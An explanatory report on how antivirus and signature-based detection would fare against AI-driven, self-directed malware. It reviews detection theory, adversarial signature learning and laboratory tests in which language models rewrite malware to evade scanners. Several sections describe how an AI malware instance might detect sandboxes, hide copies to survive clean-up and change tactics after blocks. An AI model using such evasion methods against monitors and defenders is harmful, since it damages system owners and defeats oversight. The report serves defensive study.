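# Antivirus and signature-based defences against self-directed, intelligent malware

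## How antivirus works, and what self-directed malware would change

Antivirus software searches a computer for malware and blocks or removes what it finds. Malware is software made or used to do things on a computer without its owner's permission, such as stealing documents or encrypting them for ransom. Some malware copies itself. A virus inserts copies of itself into other programs, while a worm spreads from machine to machine over a network and needs no host program.

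Antivirus software has long relied mainly on signatures, which are stored patterns such as a file's fingerprint or a sequence of bytes. It compares the files on a machine with a list of these signatures. This method detects only malware that someone has already seen. That limit has been tolerable because a virus or worm that spreads widely has usually been the same program in every copy. It could be much more serious against software that spread like a worm but whose every copy could reason about the machine it was on, change its approach and cooperate with other copies.

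### From first victim to signature

The cycle starts when new malware reaches a machine, the antivirus program finds no match on its list, and the malware runs. Sooner or later someone notices, perhaps because files have vanished or network traffic has jumped. The victim then sends a copy of the suspicious file to the antivirus vendor. The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in 2013, tells organisations to prepare for this step.

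The vendor's analysts and automated systems take the sample apart and run it under observation, looking for a pattern that the malware contains and legitimate software does not. They test the pattern on clean files first to check for false positives, which are alarms over harmless files. The vendor then sends the pattern to all its customers as a new signature, and every updated machine blocks the file that got past the first one.

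The delay matters because a worm keeps spreading while the analysts work. The NIST guide measures the delay in hours and notes that one vendor may have a signature several hours before another. Network administrators can sometimes respond faster with a customisable intrusion prevention system, which inspects traffic instead of files. They can write a rule against a major new threat in minutes and block it hours before the antivirus signature arrives.

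Spafford (1994) explained in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* why a somewhat outdated list of virus patterns was still useful. Several dozen new viruses a week were appearing for MS-DOS, then the operating system of most personal computers, but few would ever become widespread, so the list covered most of the viruses a user was likely to meet. Adding patterns also had a drawback, since each one raised the odds of matching an innocent program.

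### A signature at work

The EICAR test file shows how signature detection works. Two antivirus research bodies, EICAR and CARO, developed it so that people could check their antivirus software without handling a real virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with live viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. The file is 68 bytes of typeable characters, and when run it only prints a line of text. Antivirus products report it as if it were a virus because their makers agreed to add it to their lists. In *Throwback Thursday*, Grooten (2018) describes scanning the file as one of the first things the VB100 test laboratory does after setting up a product.

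The product needs no view on whether the file is harmful. It finds a match and raises the alarm.

What counts as a match depends on the kind of signature. The strictest kind is a fingerprint of the whole file, also called a hash, which is a number that a fixed formula computes from every byte. One common formula, SHA-256, produces 64 digits in base 16. For the 68-byte test file, Broadcom's *Create a Malicious Test File (EICAR)* lists a fingerprint that begins 275A021B. Adding a single line break at the end, which a text editor may do automatically, changes the fingerprint to one that begins 131F95C5, as listed in an old copy of Wikipedia's *EICAR test file*. The two fingerprints match in 3 of their 64 places. Two random numbers of that length would match in about 4, so the second fingerprint doesn't show that the files are almost the same.

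A product that had only the first fingerprint would miss the longer file. EICAR's looser matching rule accepts a file that begins with the 68 characters, optionally followed by blank characters up to a total length of 128, so a product that applies this rule catches both versions.

Real signatures show the same range. For the open-source antivirus engine ClamAV, *File hash signatures* recommends whole-file fingerprints as the easiest kind to make, but only against "static malware", because changing one byte ends the match. The engine can also fingerprint one section of a Windows program, or the table of outside functions the program uses. Cisco's instructions for writing custom ClamAV signatures also cover patterns in the body of a file, which can specify a position or contain wildcards. A well-chosen pattern survives many small edits, but fails when someone rewrites the part of the program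 it matches.

Virus writers were evading simple byte matching by 1994, when Spafford described polymorphic viruses, which encrypt or rearrange their code differently at each infection but still do the same thing. Scanners with more elaborate checks, which in effect undid the disguise, could still find most of them. People had written the rule that generated the disguises, and it didn't change, so analysts who had worked it out once could apply that knowledge to all the virus's descendants.

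### The layers added since

Today's antivirus products do more than match signatures. Y-Security's *M1049 Antivirus/Antimalware* reproduces an entry from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods and countermeasures. The entry describes antivirus as a combination of signatures, heuristics and behavioural analysis. Heuristics are rules of thumb about suspicious traits, such as a program that arrives scrambled and unpacks itself when it starts. They can catch a file that matches no known pattern, but they also produce more false positives.

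Reputation checks consider a file's history: how many machines have it, how long it has been around, who signed it. This layer has an awkward consequence for malware that rewrites itself. A version made for one machine matches no signature, but it is also a file that no other machine in the world has, and that alone may justify a closer look. (A small company's home-made accounting program is just as rare, which is why rarity cannot settle the matter.)

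Other layers look at what a program does. To malware analysts, a sandbox is an isolated environment in which a suspicious program runs while the product watches it. Behavioural detection watches programs on the real machine. Spafford described early versions of this idea, with monitors that intercepted attempts to rewrite the startup section of a disk and integrity checkers that flagged any altered file, even if the virus responsible was unknown. The 2013 NIST guide describes products that followed running processes, file changes and network traffic on each machine and compared them with expected activity to catch both known and unknown attacks.

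Endpoint detection and response (EDR) builds on this. It records activity on each machine, raises alarms and lets defenders cut a machine off from the network. It differs from a scanner mainly in keeping this record, which defenders can use to reconstruct how an intruder got in, even if every step looked harmless at the time.

None of these layers can be perfect, because no program can sort every virus from every harmless program without error, as Evans shows in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. He adds that this leaves plenty of room for detectors that work well in practice. The practical limits matter more here. According to the NIST guide, antivirus products worked primarily by looking for characteristics of known malware, even with behavioural monitoring available, and did less well against malware tailored to its target.

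### A worm with a fixed method

WannaCry, the worm that encrypted files on computers around the world in May 2017 and demanded payment for their release, shows how defenders benefit when malware cannot change its behaviour. Every copy spread through the same flaw in the Windows file-sharing service, for which Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier, so patching a machine closed that route of attack. Every copy also tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins halted most of the outbreak by registering that address.

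People have cited WannaCry as an AI attack. Expel's *AI malware* traces the claim to a research paper that has since been withdrawn, and points out that the worm appeared five years before today's generative AI tools were released. WannaCry could not recognise that a machine was patched and look for another way in, so someone would have had to write a new version to do that.

That was true of self-copying software in general when Spafford wrote that programmers were the only source of change in computer viruses. He could imagine a virus complex enough to evolve on its own, but thought it would be many orders of magnitude larger than the programs it infected, and probably too large to run on enough machines. He did not foresee that a small program might query a large model running elsewhere.

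### Three degrees of AI involvement

In this report, self-directed malware means malware that chooses its next step by running or consulting an AI model instead of following a fixed script. An instance is one running copy of it. News reports use "AI malware" much more broadly, so it helps to ask when the AI is used.

In the first degree, an attacker uses AI only before release, to write or debug code, and the released malware is an ordinary program. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that AI made attackers more productive in the last quarter of 2025 at developing malware, researching targets and deceiving people. The cycle of sample and signature still applies to such malware, though it may have to run faster if attackers produce more programs.

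In the second degree, the malware queries a model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first cases its researchers had identified. One was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. The program asked a model on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for Windows commands to collect system information and copy documents. It then ran the model's output without checking it. The attackers had already decided what to steal, and the model only supplied the commands.

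PROMPTFLUX, the other well-known case in the Google report, was meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code so that antivirus would not recognise it. One version called for a complete rewrite every hour. But its author had switched off a self-update function, and the researchers judged the program to be experimental and unable to break into a network as they found it. Relying on someone else's model is also a weakness, because the malware can lose access to it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX.

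Other samples show how uneven this work has been. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises two programs examined by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One was a data-stealing program whose connection to a model did not work. The other used a model to assess whether the machine was safe for the malware before installing its payload. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) found that a larger collection of 405 samples consisted mostly of proofs of concept, test material and researchers' submissions.

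In the third degree, each copy of the malware plans for itself. It works as an AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that it can act in several steps towards a goal. It inspects the machine it is on, decides what to try, reads the result and tries something else if that failed. PROMPTSTEAL did none of this. Researchers in Toronto have built a worm along these lines in a laboratory. Outside laboratories, *AI Malware*, a review of cases up to late 2025 by the security company Recorded Future, found no verified campaign that ran from start to finish without human oversight, and no confirmed malware that carried its own model and ran it on a victim's machine.

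Self-directed malware's need for a model is the modern form of Spafford's size problem. Capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, take up gigabytes and need strong hardware. The malware must therefore bring a model with it, which is very conspicuous, use one already on the machine, or stay connected to one elsewhere. Defenders can look for signs of each.

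### Five assumptions that an intelligent instance might break

The antivirus cycle is worthwhile only if certain assumptions about the malware hold. The five most important could fail separately, and each is followed by a hypothesis about malware of the third degree.

1. *The same code recurs on many machines.* A signature taken from one infection is worthless if the next one looks different. An instance might write a new version of itself for every machine it enters. Polymorphic viruses did something similar by a fixed rule, whereas a model could alter the program's structure and its functions with no single rule for analysts to work out. Some parts may have to recur all the same. In the hourly version of PROMPTFLUX, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, each rewrite had to preserve the decoy program, the key for access to Gemini and the instructions for the next rewrite.

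2. *One victim's sample protects the others.* This could fail even if the code stayed the same. Analysts who study a worm like WannaCry learn which flaw to patch, and the lesson holds for every other machine. An instance that looked for its own way in might use a stolen password on one machine and an unpatched program on the next, so that a full account of the first break-in would do little for the second victim. Instances that exchanged messages could also run the cycle in reverse, with one blocked copy warning the rest about what had stopped it. How much variety is really open to them is uncertain, because most networks have a limited number of weak points and attackers tend to find the same ones.

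3. *The attack involves a file that can be scanned.* Human intruders already get around this by using stolen passwords and the administrative tools that come with the operating system. An instance might do so routinely, composing each command when it needs it and leaving no malicious program on the disk. PROMPTSTEAL went part of the way: the program was a file, but the commands that did the stealing were not in it. Scanners would then have little to read. Behavioural detection and EDR would still have the commands themselves, and the traffic to whatever model was producing them.

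4. *Behaviour stays the same once analysts have described it.* Sandboxes depend on this, and so do many behavioural rules. An instance might suspect that it was in a sandbox and act like a dull office program until it got out. Malware has long made such checks by fixed tests, which sandbox builders can learn and satisfy; a model could weigh many small clues at once, as the Unit 42 sample that consulted one before installing its payload was perhaps meant to do. An instance might also change its tactics after a block, where a fixed program would repeat itself. Its goals limit this freedom, though. A worm that never contacts another machine does not spread, and a thief that never sends data out has stolen nothing.

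5. *Cleaning a machine ends its infection.* Even ordinary malware strains this one, since a cleaned machine with the same open flaw can catch the same worm again. The NIST guide therefore advises keeping emergency restrictions in place until the number of infected and still vulnerable machines is low enough for new incidents to matter little. An intelligent instance might prepare for its own removal by hiding copies elsewhere or collecting passwords that would let another instance back in. The survivors might notice that a machine had gone silent and return by a route that the clean-up had not closed. If that happened, wiping one machine at a time would achieve little while any instance within reach of it was still running, and defenders would need to find and cut off the whole group at about the same time.

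## What has been proved about detecting malicious programs

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no virus detector can avoid every mistake, even if its vendor keeps adding better patterns, longer sandbox runs and new behavioural rules. The proof is short and works for very simple viruses, so it settles less about self-directed malware than it might seem to. A later result, about learning signatures from samples that the attacker chooses, is more relevant to defending against an intelligent opponent.

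### A program that contradicts its detector

Fred Cohen began experimenting with computer viruses in 1983 and argued a year later, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), that no perfect virus detector can exist. People usually cite the version in his *Computer Viruses* (1987). Cohen counts a program as a virus if it inserts copies of itself into other programs, even if the copies are altered. To prove this limit on detection, he assumes that a perfect detector exists and describes a program that the detector must misclassify.

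1. Suppose that D is a perfect detector. Given the text of any program, D always finishes. It returns "virus" if the program infects others and "harmless" if it does not.
2. D is itself a program, so another program can contain it and run it.
3. Write a program called CV (Cohen's name for it is "contradictory-virus") that runs D on CV's own text. If D returns "harmless", CV infects another program. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing.
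4. Suppose D returns "virus". Then CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
5. Suppose D returns "harmless". Then CV infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.
6. D has no other result to give. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist.

Computer scientists call a problem undecidable when no program can give the right answer for every possible input. Some individual cases can still be settled. For example, a program with no instruction for writing to files is plainly not a virus in Cohen's sense.

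Cohen's argument had a small gap. In *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, Selçuk, Orhan and Batur credit Franz Steinparz with noticing it in 1991. If D were itself a virus, CV would infect files merely by running D, so D could correctly return "virus". Cohen had already published a more formal proof in 1989. It starts from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in the 1930s.

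Evans gives a version of this second route that is easy to follow. Take any program P and attach an infection routine to its end. The combined program reaches the routine only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector, applied to the combined program, would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Turing showed that no program can do that for every P. (P might infect something on its own before it finishes. Evans deals with this by first redirecting all of P's changes to temporary copies of the files, which disappear afterwards.)

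Much the same argument applies to behaviour other than infection. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if a question about what programs do has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. A perfect detector of password theft is therefore impossible for the same reason as a perfect detector of viruses.

Running a program can, however, reveal that it is a virus if the observer sees it infect something. If it has infected nothing so far, the observer still doesn't know what it will do next. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to AI agents, states the general form of this asymmetry: some machine can confirm every program that halts, but none can confirm every program that does not. Similarly, a sandbox can catch a program misbehaving but cannot in general show that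 a program that hasn't misbehaved is safe, however long it runs.

Cohen also proved that no general procedure can always determine whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. Suppose that a checker could do this. Two variants could each run the checker on the pair of them, then act differently if it returned "equivalent" and identically if it returned "different", so the checker would be wrong either way. The result matters to antivirus vendors because they would like one signature to cover a whole family of viruses.

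### One virus that every detector gets wrong

David Chess and Steve White showed in 2000 that there can be a virus that no detector recognises without error, even once analysts have a copy of it. Cohen's theorem had left this open, because it shows only that every detector fails on some virus. *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a post on Juan Tapiador's blog 3OHA, reproduces Chess and White's example, which they called W.

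Each copy of W contains a replaceable part and begins by running that part on the copy's own text. If the result is "true", the copy stops. If the result is "false", the copy puts a random new program in the replaceable part and spreads.

Any program C meant to detect W fails on at least one possible copy of W, the one that has C as its replaceable part. If C returns "true" for that copy, the copy stops without spreading, so C has raised a false alarm. If C returns "false", the copy spreads and C has missed it. Selçuk and colleagues explain that the result still holds under a looser standard of detection, which lets C return either answer for programs that carry some other virus.

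W is nevertheless easy to stop. A scanner could flag every program built on W's frame, whatever the replaceable part contained. It would catch every copy that spreads, and its false alarms would be programs that have W's frame but do nothing, which no user would miss. This is consistent with Chess and White's result, which rules out only detectors without false positives.

W fills its replaceable part at random, so it is mathematically possible for a copy to contain a working duplicate of a particular antivirus product. The odds of such a copy turning up on a real machine are negligible unless someone puts it there on purpose.

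### A known virus of limited length

Real scanners have an easier job than D because they look for known viruses on familiar kinds of machine. If the virus never changes, the search is quick, since a standard method can search a program of length N for a fixed pattern of length M in at most N + M steps. In *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete*, Spinellis (2003) examined how hard the job becomes when a known virus of limited length mutates.

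His answer involves a problem called satisfiability, which asks whether a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of values. Checking one choice is easy, but finding one that works may mean trying a great many, since each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and 100 variables allow about 10³⁰. Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems where a proposed solution is quick to check. It is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

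Spinellis turned the puzzle into a virus. Each copy carries a formula, a counter and a flag that starts as false. To make the next copy, it reads the counter's binary digits as values for the variables and tests the formula. It sets the flag to true if the formula holds, and adds one to the counter. A flag that has become true stays true. His example uses the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", which has two variables and so four combinations:

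| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations the counter is at 4 and the flag is true. Suppose a detector could determine, quickly and without error, whether a program with those two values was a descendant of the original virus. Its answer would also solve the puzzle, because such a descendant exists only if some combination makes the formula true. A fast and fully reliable detector for mutating viruses would therefore be a fast method for solving satisfiability.

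Spinellis also described a detector that avoids the difficulty. It reports any program that contains this virus's copying function, ignoring the counter and the flag, and runs in time proportional to the program's length. It also reports combinations that the virus could never produce. Strictly speaking, these are errors, but he thought users would probably tolerate them.

The more a virus varies between copies, the more false positives a scanner has to accept to detect it. If most of the code changes, the part that stays constant may be only a few bytes long, and short patterns occur by accident. Spinellis gave the example of an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files, which is likely to contain any given 4-byte pattern. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values and the disk has about 18 billion positions, so a random pattern should turn up about four times. He left open whether mutation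 could push scanners to the point where they either flagged large numbers of innocent files or missed real viruses. A theorem can't answer that, because it depends on how much of its code a virus can change and still work. The measured evasion rates of rewritten malware are better evidence.

### Working around the theorems

Selçuk and colleagues list three more tasks that researchers have proved undecidable: telling whether a program contains a given harmful routine in any form, whether it will unpack hidden code and run it, and whether it has a hidden function that waits for a trigger, such as a date or a command from the network. All three proofs start from the halting problem. In each case, the researchers who proved the result also built a useful tool by accepting some limitation.

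Christodorescu and colleagues wrote templates for two routines common in email worms, one that decrypts the worm's own code and one that sends mass mail. Their tool compared programs with the templates and returned either "yes" or "don't know". It recognised all seven variants of the worm Netsky and all seven of Bagle. It missed the worm Sober because it could not follow calls to a particular Windows library. It raised no false alarms on a collection of harmless programs, but it could not disassemble 2.22% of them.

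Royal and colleagues detected unpacking by running a program for a limited number of instructions and comparing the code it executed with the code visible at the start. Their tool exposed hidden code in many samples that a popular signature-based tool had missed. Brumley and colleagues searched for triggers by working out which conditions would send a program down each path. They found the trigger in every real sample they tried, in 2 to 28 minutes.

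These trials were modest, and the malware in them could not respond to the tools. They still show that a task can be undecidable in general but manageable for much of the malware that people write.

The reason, Evans explains, is that the theorem only requires a detector to make at least one mistake. A detector that failed only on a program like CV and was right about everything else would be consistent with Cohen's proof. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), which applies Rice's theorem to controls on AI agents, adds that better tools give better approximations but will still have false positives, false negatives or both. Neither the theorem nor its proof contains an error rate, so nobody can use them to estimate how much malware a real product will miss.

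Turing's model assumes unlimited memory, whereas real computers have a finite amount, but this technical objection to the theorem is of little practical help. With finite memory, one could in principle simulate a program until it either finished or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself for ever. However, even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with about 39,000 digits, and Evans accepts that simulation on this scale is out of the question.

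He gives more weight to the defender's ability to interfere with a suspicious program, not just judge it. Behavioural detectors can stop a program as it tries to do something harmful, and he sees no theoretical reason why they could not be perfect. This appears to directly contradict Cohen, who concluded that precise detection by behaviour is also undecidable. Cohen's example was the compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, and whether a given use of it is an attack depends on the input. A detector would therefore have to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, which brings back the original problem.

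Cohen and Evans are describing different tasks. Cohen's detector has to determine what a program's actions amount to, including future ones, while Evans's monitor only has to recognise a forbidden step when the program attempts it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites a result by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider that makes this difference precise. An analysis that finishes before the program runs can enforce only decidable policies. A monitor has a looser limit, which is that any breach of the policy must show up after a finite number of steps. "Never alter another program" is such a policy. On a machine that enforced it, CV could run its copy of D, get the answer "harmless" and try to infect a file, but the monitor would block the change.

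The hard part is then choosing the policy. A ban on altering other programs stops every virus in Cohen's sense, but it also stops software updates. Evans says the real challenge is to define malicious behaviour precisely enough to block it without blocking useful work. This is harder when malware logs in with a stolen password and uses ordinary administrative tools, because the policy may have to allow each step. Cohen doubted that detection would be enough and concluded that only limits on sharing between users and programs would protect a system.

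### What the theorems say about intelligence

These results apply even to simple viruses. CV is a few lines long, and Cohen reports that some of the viruses in his experiments took fewer than 100 bytes. According to *The Two Boundaries*, Rice's theorem applies to AI agents because people write them in general-purpose languages such as Python. It applies to a ten-line Python script for the same reason. Antivirus software has had this limit from the beginning, so undecidability is not evidence that AI will defeat it.

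The theorems guarantee that detectors make mistakes, but someone still has to find them. An intelligent opponent matters because it can affect how often real malware exploits those mistakes. Cohen gave the example of a scanner that refused to run any program whose first line was 1234567, the marker in his sample virus. An attacker who knew about the scanner could change the marker to 123456. Cohen concluded that a detection scheme exists for any particular virus, but that no scheme can catch every virus. Which side is ahead depends on who adapted most recently, and so far people have done the adapting.

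### When the attacker chooses the samples

In the 2000s, fast-spreading worms led researchers to build systems that generated signatures automatically. These systems collected malicious and normal network traffic and extracted byte patterns that appeared only in the malicious traffic. Newsome, Karp and Song reported in *Polygraph* (2005) that this could work even for worms that changed their contents at every infection attempt. Their signatures combined several short pieces of the attack that stayed the same.

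In *Paragraph*, the same three researchers were soon more cautious (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006). They pointed out that the first systems had succeeded against opponents who did not adapt, and that wide use would give attackers a reason to adapt. An attacker could mislead the learning system using only correctly labelled samples. One method was to add red herrings, which are rare patterns that the attack doesn't need and can drop later.

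Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, generalised these tricks into a theorem about all systems of this type. In their model, the true signature is a set of n short byte patterns, and a sample is malicious exactly when it contains all of them. The attacker surrounds each true pattern with decoys that look just as suspicious to the learning system. If each true pattern and its decoys form a group of r patterns, there are rⁿ possible signatures.

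The contest then runs in rounds. In each one, the attacker chooses a sample and the system predicts whether it is malicious. The system always learns the correct answer afterwards and may update its signature before the next sample. The attacker tries to cause as many mistakes as possible.

Venkataraman and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic system to make at least n log₂ r mistakes, where n is the number of true patterns and r is the number of candidates for each. Suppose that the system has found four of five true patterns and has 1,000 candidates for the fifth. The attacker sends a sample with the four known patterns and 500 of the candidates. In the worst case, the true pattern is among the 500 left out if the system predicts "malicious", and among the 500 included if it predicts "harmless". Either way, the system is wrong and eliminates only half of the candidates.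 It therefore makes about ten mistakes to find one pattern among 1,000, and about fifty to find all five.

Fifty mistakes may be bearable, and a known learning method called Winnow does nearly as well as the theorem allows, with a bound of n(log r + log n). The position is much worse for a system that must avoid one kind of error altogether. The last column here works out the bounds for five true patterns in groups of 1,000:

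| Type of learning system | Mistakes an attacker can force | With n = 5, r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, either kind of error allowed | n log₂ r | about 50 |
| Randomised, either kind of error allowed | ½ n log₂ r on average | about 25 |
| No false positives allowed | n(r − 1) missed attacks | 4,995 |
| No false negatives allowed | rⁿ − 1 false alarms | about 10¹⁵ |

A system that must never raise a false alarm can flag a sample only if it contains every pattern, including decoys, that all the malicious samples so far have shared. The attacker can leave out one decoy at a time, and each omission gets another attack through. If the system must never miss an attack, it has to flag anything that could still match the true signature. The attacker sends harmless samples that each contain one possible combination of patterns, and each false alarm rules out only that combination.

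The theorem includes an allowance t for missed attacks. In this last case, raising t from 0 to 2 cuts the number of false alarms that an attacker can force from about 10¹⁵ to about 100,000. Antivirus vendors' tests on clean files suggest that they tend to prefer missing attacks to raising false alarms. An attacker who knew this would concentrate on getting attacks through, and the relevant figure would be closer to 4,995 than to 50.

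The bounds are much lower if the attack looks very different from normal traffic. Venkataraman and colleagues measured this with an overlap ratio d, the fraction of the true patterns that appear together in normal traffic. For systems that add up weighted evidence from each pattern, the number of mistakes an attacker can force is log r to the base 1/d. With groups of 1,000, that is about 10 mistakes if half of the true patterns appear together in normal traffic, and 3 if a tenth do. Automatic signatures may therefore work well against an exploit that depends on a strange combination of bytes, but they have much less evidence to work with when an intruder's activity resembles an administrator's.

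The theorem also applies only to systems that learn from features the attacker can manipulate. A human analyst who identifies the flaw the malware exploits may discard all the decoys at once.

The model makes the defender's task easier in one respect, because the true signature never changes. Every mistake gives the learning system some information, so it eventually finds the signature. In their presentation of the paper, Venkataraman and colleagues note that the system would never settle on an answer if the attacker could change too. The hypothetical instance that looks for its own way into each machine would change in this way.

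However, the attacker in the theorem does not need to be an AI. A person who knew how the system worked could prepare the whole sequence of samples in advance. Self-directed malware might make the same strategy easier by carrying it out on many machines at once, with each instance learning from what got blocked, but it would have to expose copies of itself to get much of that feedback.

The more recent *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learning system that may decline to answer. The system receives a stream of correctly labelled examples, most of them drawn at random and the rest inserted by an adversary. Declining counts as an error only on the randomly drawn examples. This is closer to a vendor's situation, where most files come from ordinary customers and a doubtful one can go to an analyst. An attacker can still try to use up the analysts'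 time by making ordinary files look doubtful.

Cohen anticipated part of this contest when he discussed alarms that go off when unusual activity exceeds a threshold. He wrote that a virus can stay below the threshold if the attacker knows it. The defender might respond by varying the threshold so that the attacker cannot easily work it out. A detector that the malware has learned to avoid can still be worth running, because the virus would have to infect programs less often to stay hidden and would therefore spread more slowly.

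Cohen also proposed a defence that depended on the malware being unintelligent. His example was a doctored compiler that recognised the source code of a computer's login program and secretly added a way in for the attacker. He suggested writing a new login program so different from the old one that the compiler would not recognise it. He thought this would be safe if even the "best AI program of the day" could not match the two in the time the compiler took to run. The proof that no scanner can recognise every rewritten virus also means that no malware can recognise every rewritten program. But a language model that reads code might recognise the new login program, and the defence would then fail.

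## Laboratory tests: rewritten malware against detectors

To measure how often real detectors miss rewritten malware, researchers typically take malware that a detector recognises, rewrite it, check that it still works and count how many of the new versions get through. Most of these experiments use static scanners, which read a file without running it. Evading a static scanner is weak evidence that malware would also evade behavioural detection. *Trident* (2026) explains that attackers can easily disguise a program's code, but find it much harder to change what the program does and still cause the harm they intended.

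### Automatic rewriting before language models

Polymorphic malware that encrypts itself uses a new key for each copy, so a scanner can read only the short routine that decrypts the rest, and that routine varies too. Metamorphic malware is unencrypted and rewrites all its code in each copy, for example by replacing instructions with others that give the same result. Both methods work because different code can have the same effect, just as x + x and 2 × x always give the same number.

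Antivirus makers responded to polymorphic malware by running it in a simulated computer until it decrypted itself, then searching the result for a known pattern. Metamorphic malware was harder to detect because its copies had no common form to uncover. Still, both kinds followed fixed rules, which leave traces. Off-the-shelf obfuscation tools, which scramble a program's text to make it hard to read, also leave traces. Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* points out that defenders know these tools well and can reliably recognise their output.

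Researchers later added feedback from a detector. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) describes an early tool called Gym-malware. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, in this case for getting a file past a classifier. An attacker who can repeat the test can use each verdict to judge whether the last change helped.

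Gym-malware learned little. In its developers' trial on 200 files, it succeeded 10 to 24% of the time, about 2 percentage points more than random changes did. The developers also submitted the altered files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. For one collection, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the trained program's changes, but to 16 after random changes. Many engines seem to have relied on details that almost any change would disturb.

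### The first tests with language models

Language models rewrote malware without fixed rules but often broke the program. In 2024, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for 400 variants of four kinds of malware, and only 211 compiled into working programs, according to *MalGEN* (2025). The researchers tested 160 variants against six antivirus products. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) reports that the products were worst at detecting fileless malware, which leaves no program on the disk, and that ransomware's behaviour was more likely to reveal it.

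Unit 42's experiment, from around the end of 2024, had a better way of discarding broken versions. It used a few hundred malicious scripts in JavaScript, the language that web pages use, many written to steal passwords. A language model made small edits to each script, and the controlling program kept whichever edit most reduced the score from Unit 42's own static detector. A separate tool simulated the ways each new script could run and rejected the script if its actions had changed.

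Rewriting changed the detector's verdict from malicious to harmless for 88% of the scripts. In the worked example, three superficial edits lowered the detector's score from almost 1 to less than 0.01. Thirteen security vendors on VirusTotal had recognised the original script, but none recognised the rewritten one, even four days later. The VirusTotal result covers only that script, and the 88% applies only to a detector whose exact score the attacker could see after every edit.

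Unit 42 then made 10,000 rewritten scripts from malware from 2021 or earlier and retrained the detector on them. The detector's detection rate on real scripts from 2022 onwards rose by 10%. This is good evidence that rewritten samples can help a detector recognise future malware, but weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts, because Unit 42 reported no second round of rewriting against the retrained detector.

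### Static scanners in 2025 and 2026

*LLMalMorph* (2025) tested compiled Windows malware, which is harder to rewrite than a script. An open-weight model called Codestral rewrote parts of the source code of 10 malicious programs, and the researchers compiled 618 variants. On VirusTotal, 449 of these set off fewer alarms than the original. The researchers ran originals and variants in a sandbox and compared the requests each made to Windows. They counted a variant as still working if it matched at least 96% of the original's sequence. Here are the results for six of the programs:

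| Program | Engines detecting the original | Average for its variants | Less-detected variants that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72% | 41% | 75% |
| RansomWar | 66% | 50% | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Dexter | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Fungus | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| Conti | 65% | 64% | 20% |

Detection fell most for Exeinfector, a simple program. For most of the others, about half or more of the engines still recognised the average variant. Conti, a ransomware program, hardly became less detectable, and four in five of the variants that did become less detectable no longer passed the behaviour test.

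*LLMalMorph* also reports success rates of up to 91% against a machine-learning classifier, with the highest rate coming from one program and one style of rewriting. The classifier had recognised only 4 of the 10 original programs, and two other classifiers in the trial had recognised none of them at the chosen setting.

*SecRL-Prune* (2026) reported a larger effect in a much smaller trial. Researchers compressed two coding models by 20% and had them rewrite one function in each of three malicious scripts. On VirusTotal, 28 of 63 engines detected one of the original scripts, but only 12 detected it after one model's rewrite and 9 after the other's. The scripts were short, so one function could make up much of the text, and three scripts are too few to support a general rate.

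VirusTotal results are also an imperfect measure of what would happen on a customer's computer. VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* warns that the site uses command-line versions of the engines, while desktop products may add behavioural analysis and a firewall, which would make evasion look easier than it is. It also says that vendors often give their engines on the site stronger heuristics or unreleased signatures, which would make evasion look harder than it is.

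Košťál and Jureček worked on a far larger scale, producing about 78,000 altered Windows files from two collections. They used reinforcement learning and other automatic methods instead of language models. Their main target was EMBER, a static classifier that researchers have long used as a benchmark. After the files were altered, EMBER missed 98.4% of those it had originally detected in one collection and 92.2% in the other.

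However, EMBER had missed 58% of the first collection before anyone altered it. A newer version, EMBER2024, detected 97.6% of that collection and was much harder to evade. Most of the ten leading commercial products that Košťál and Jureček selected also resisted well, although some of the less prominent engines on VirusTotal did badly. The researchers did not check that the altered files still ran, so some of the files that evaded detection may be broken programs.

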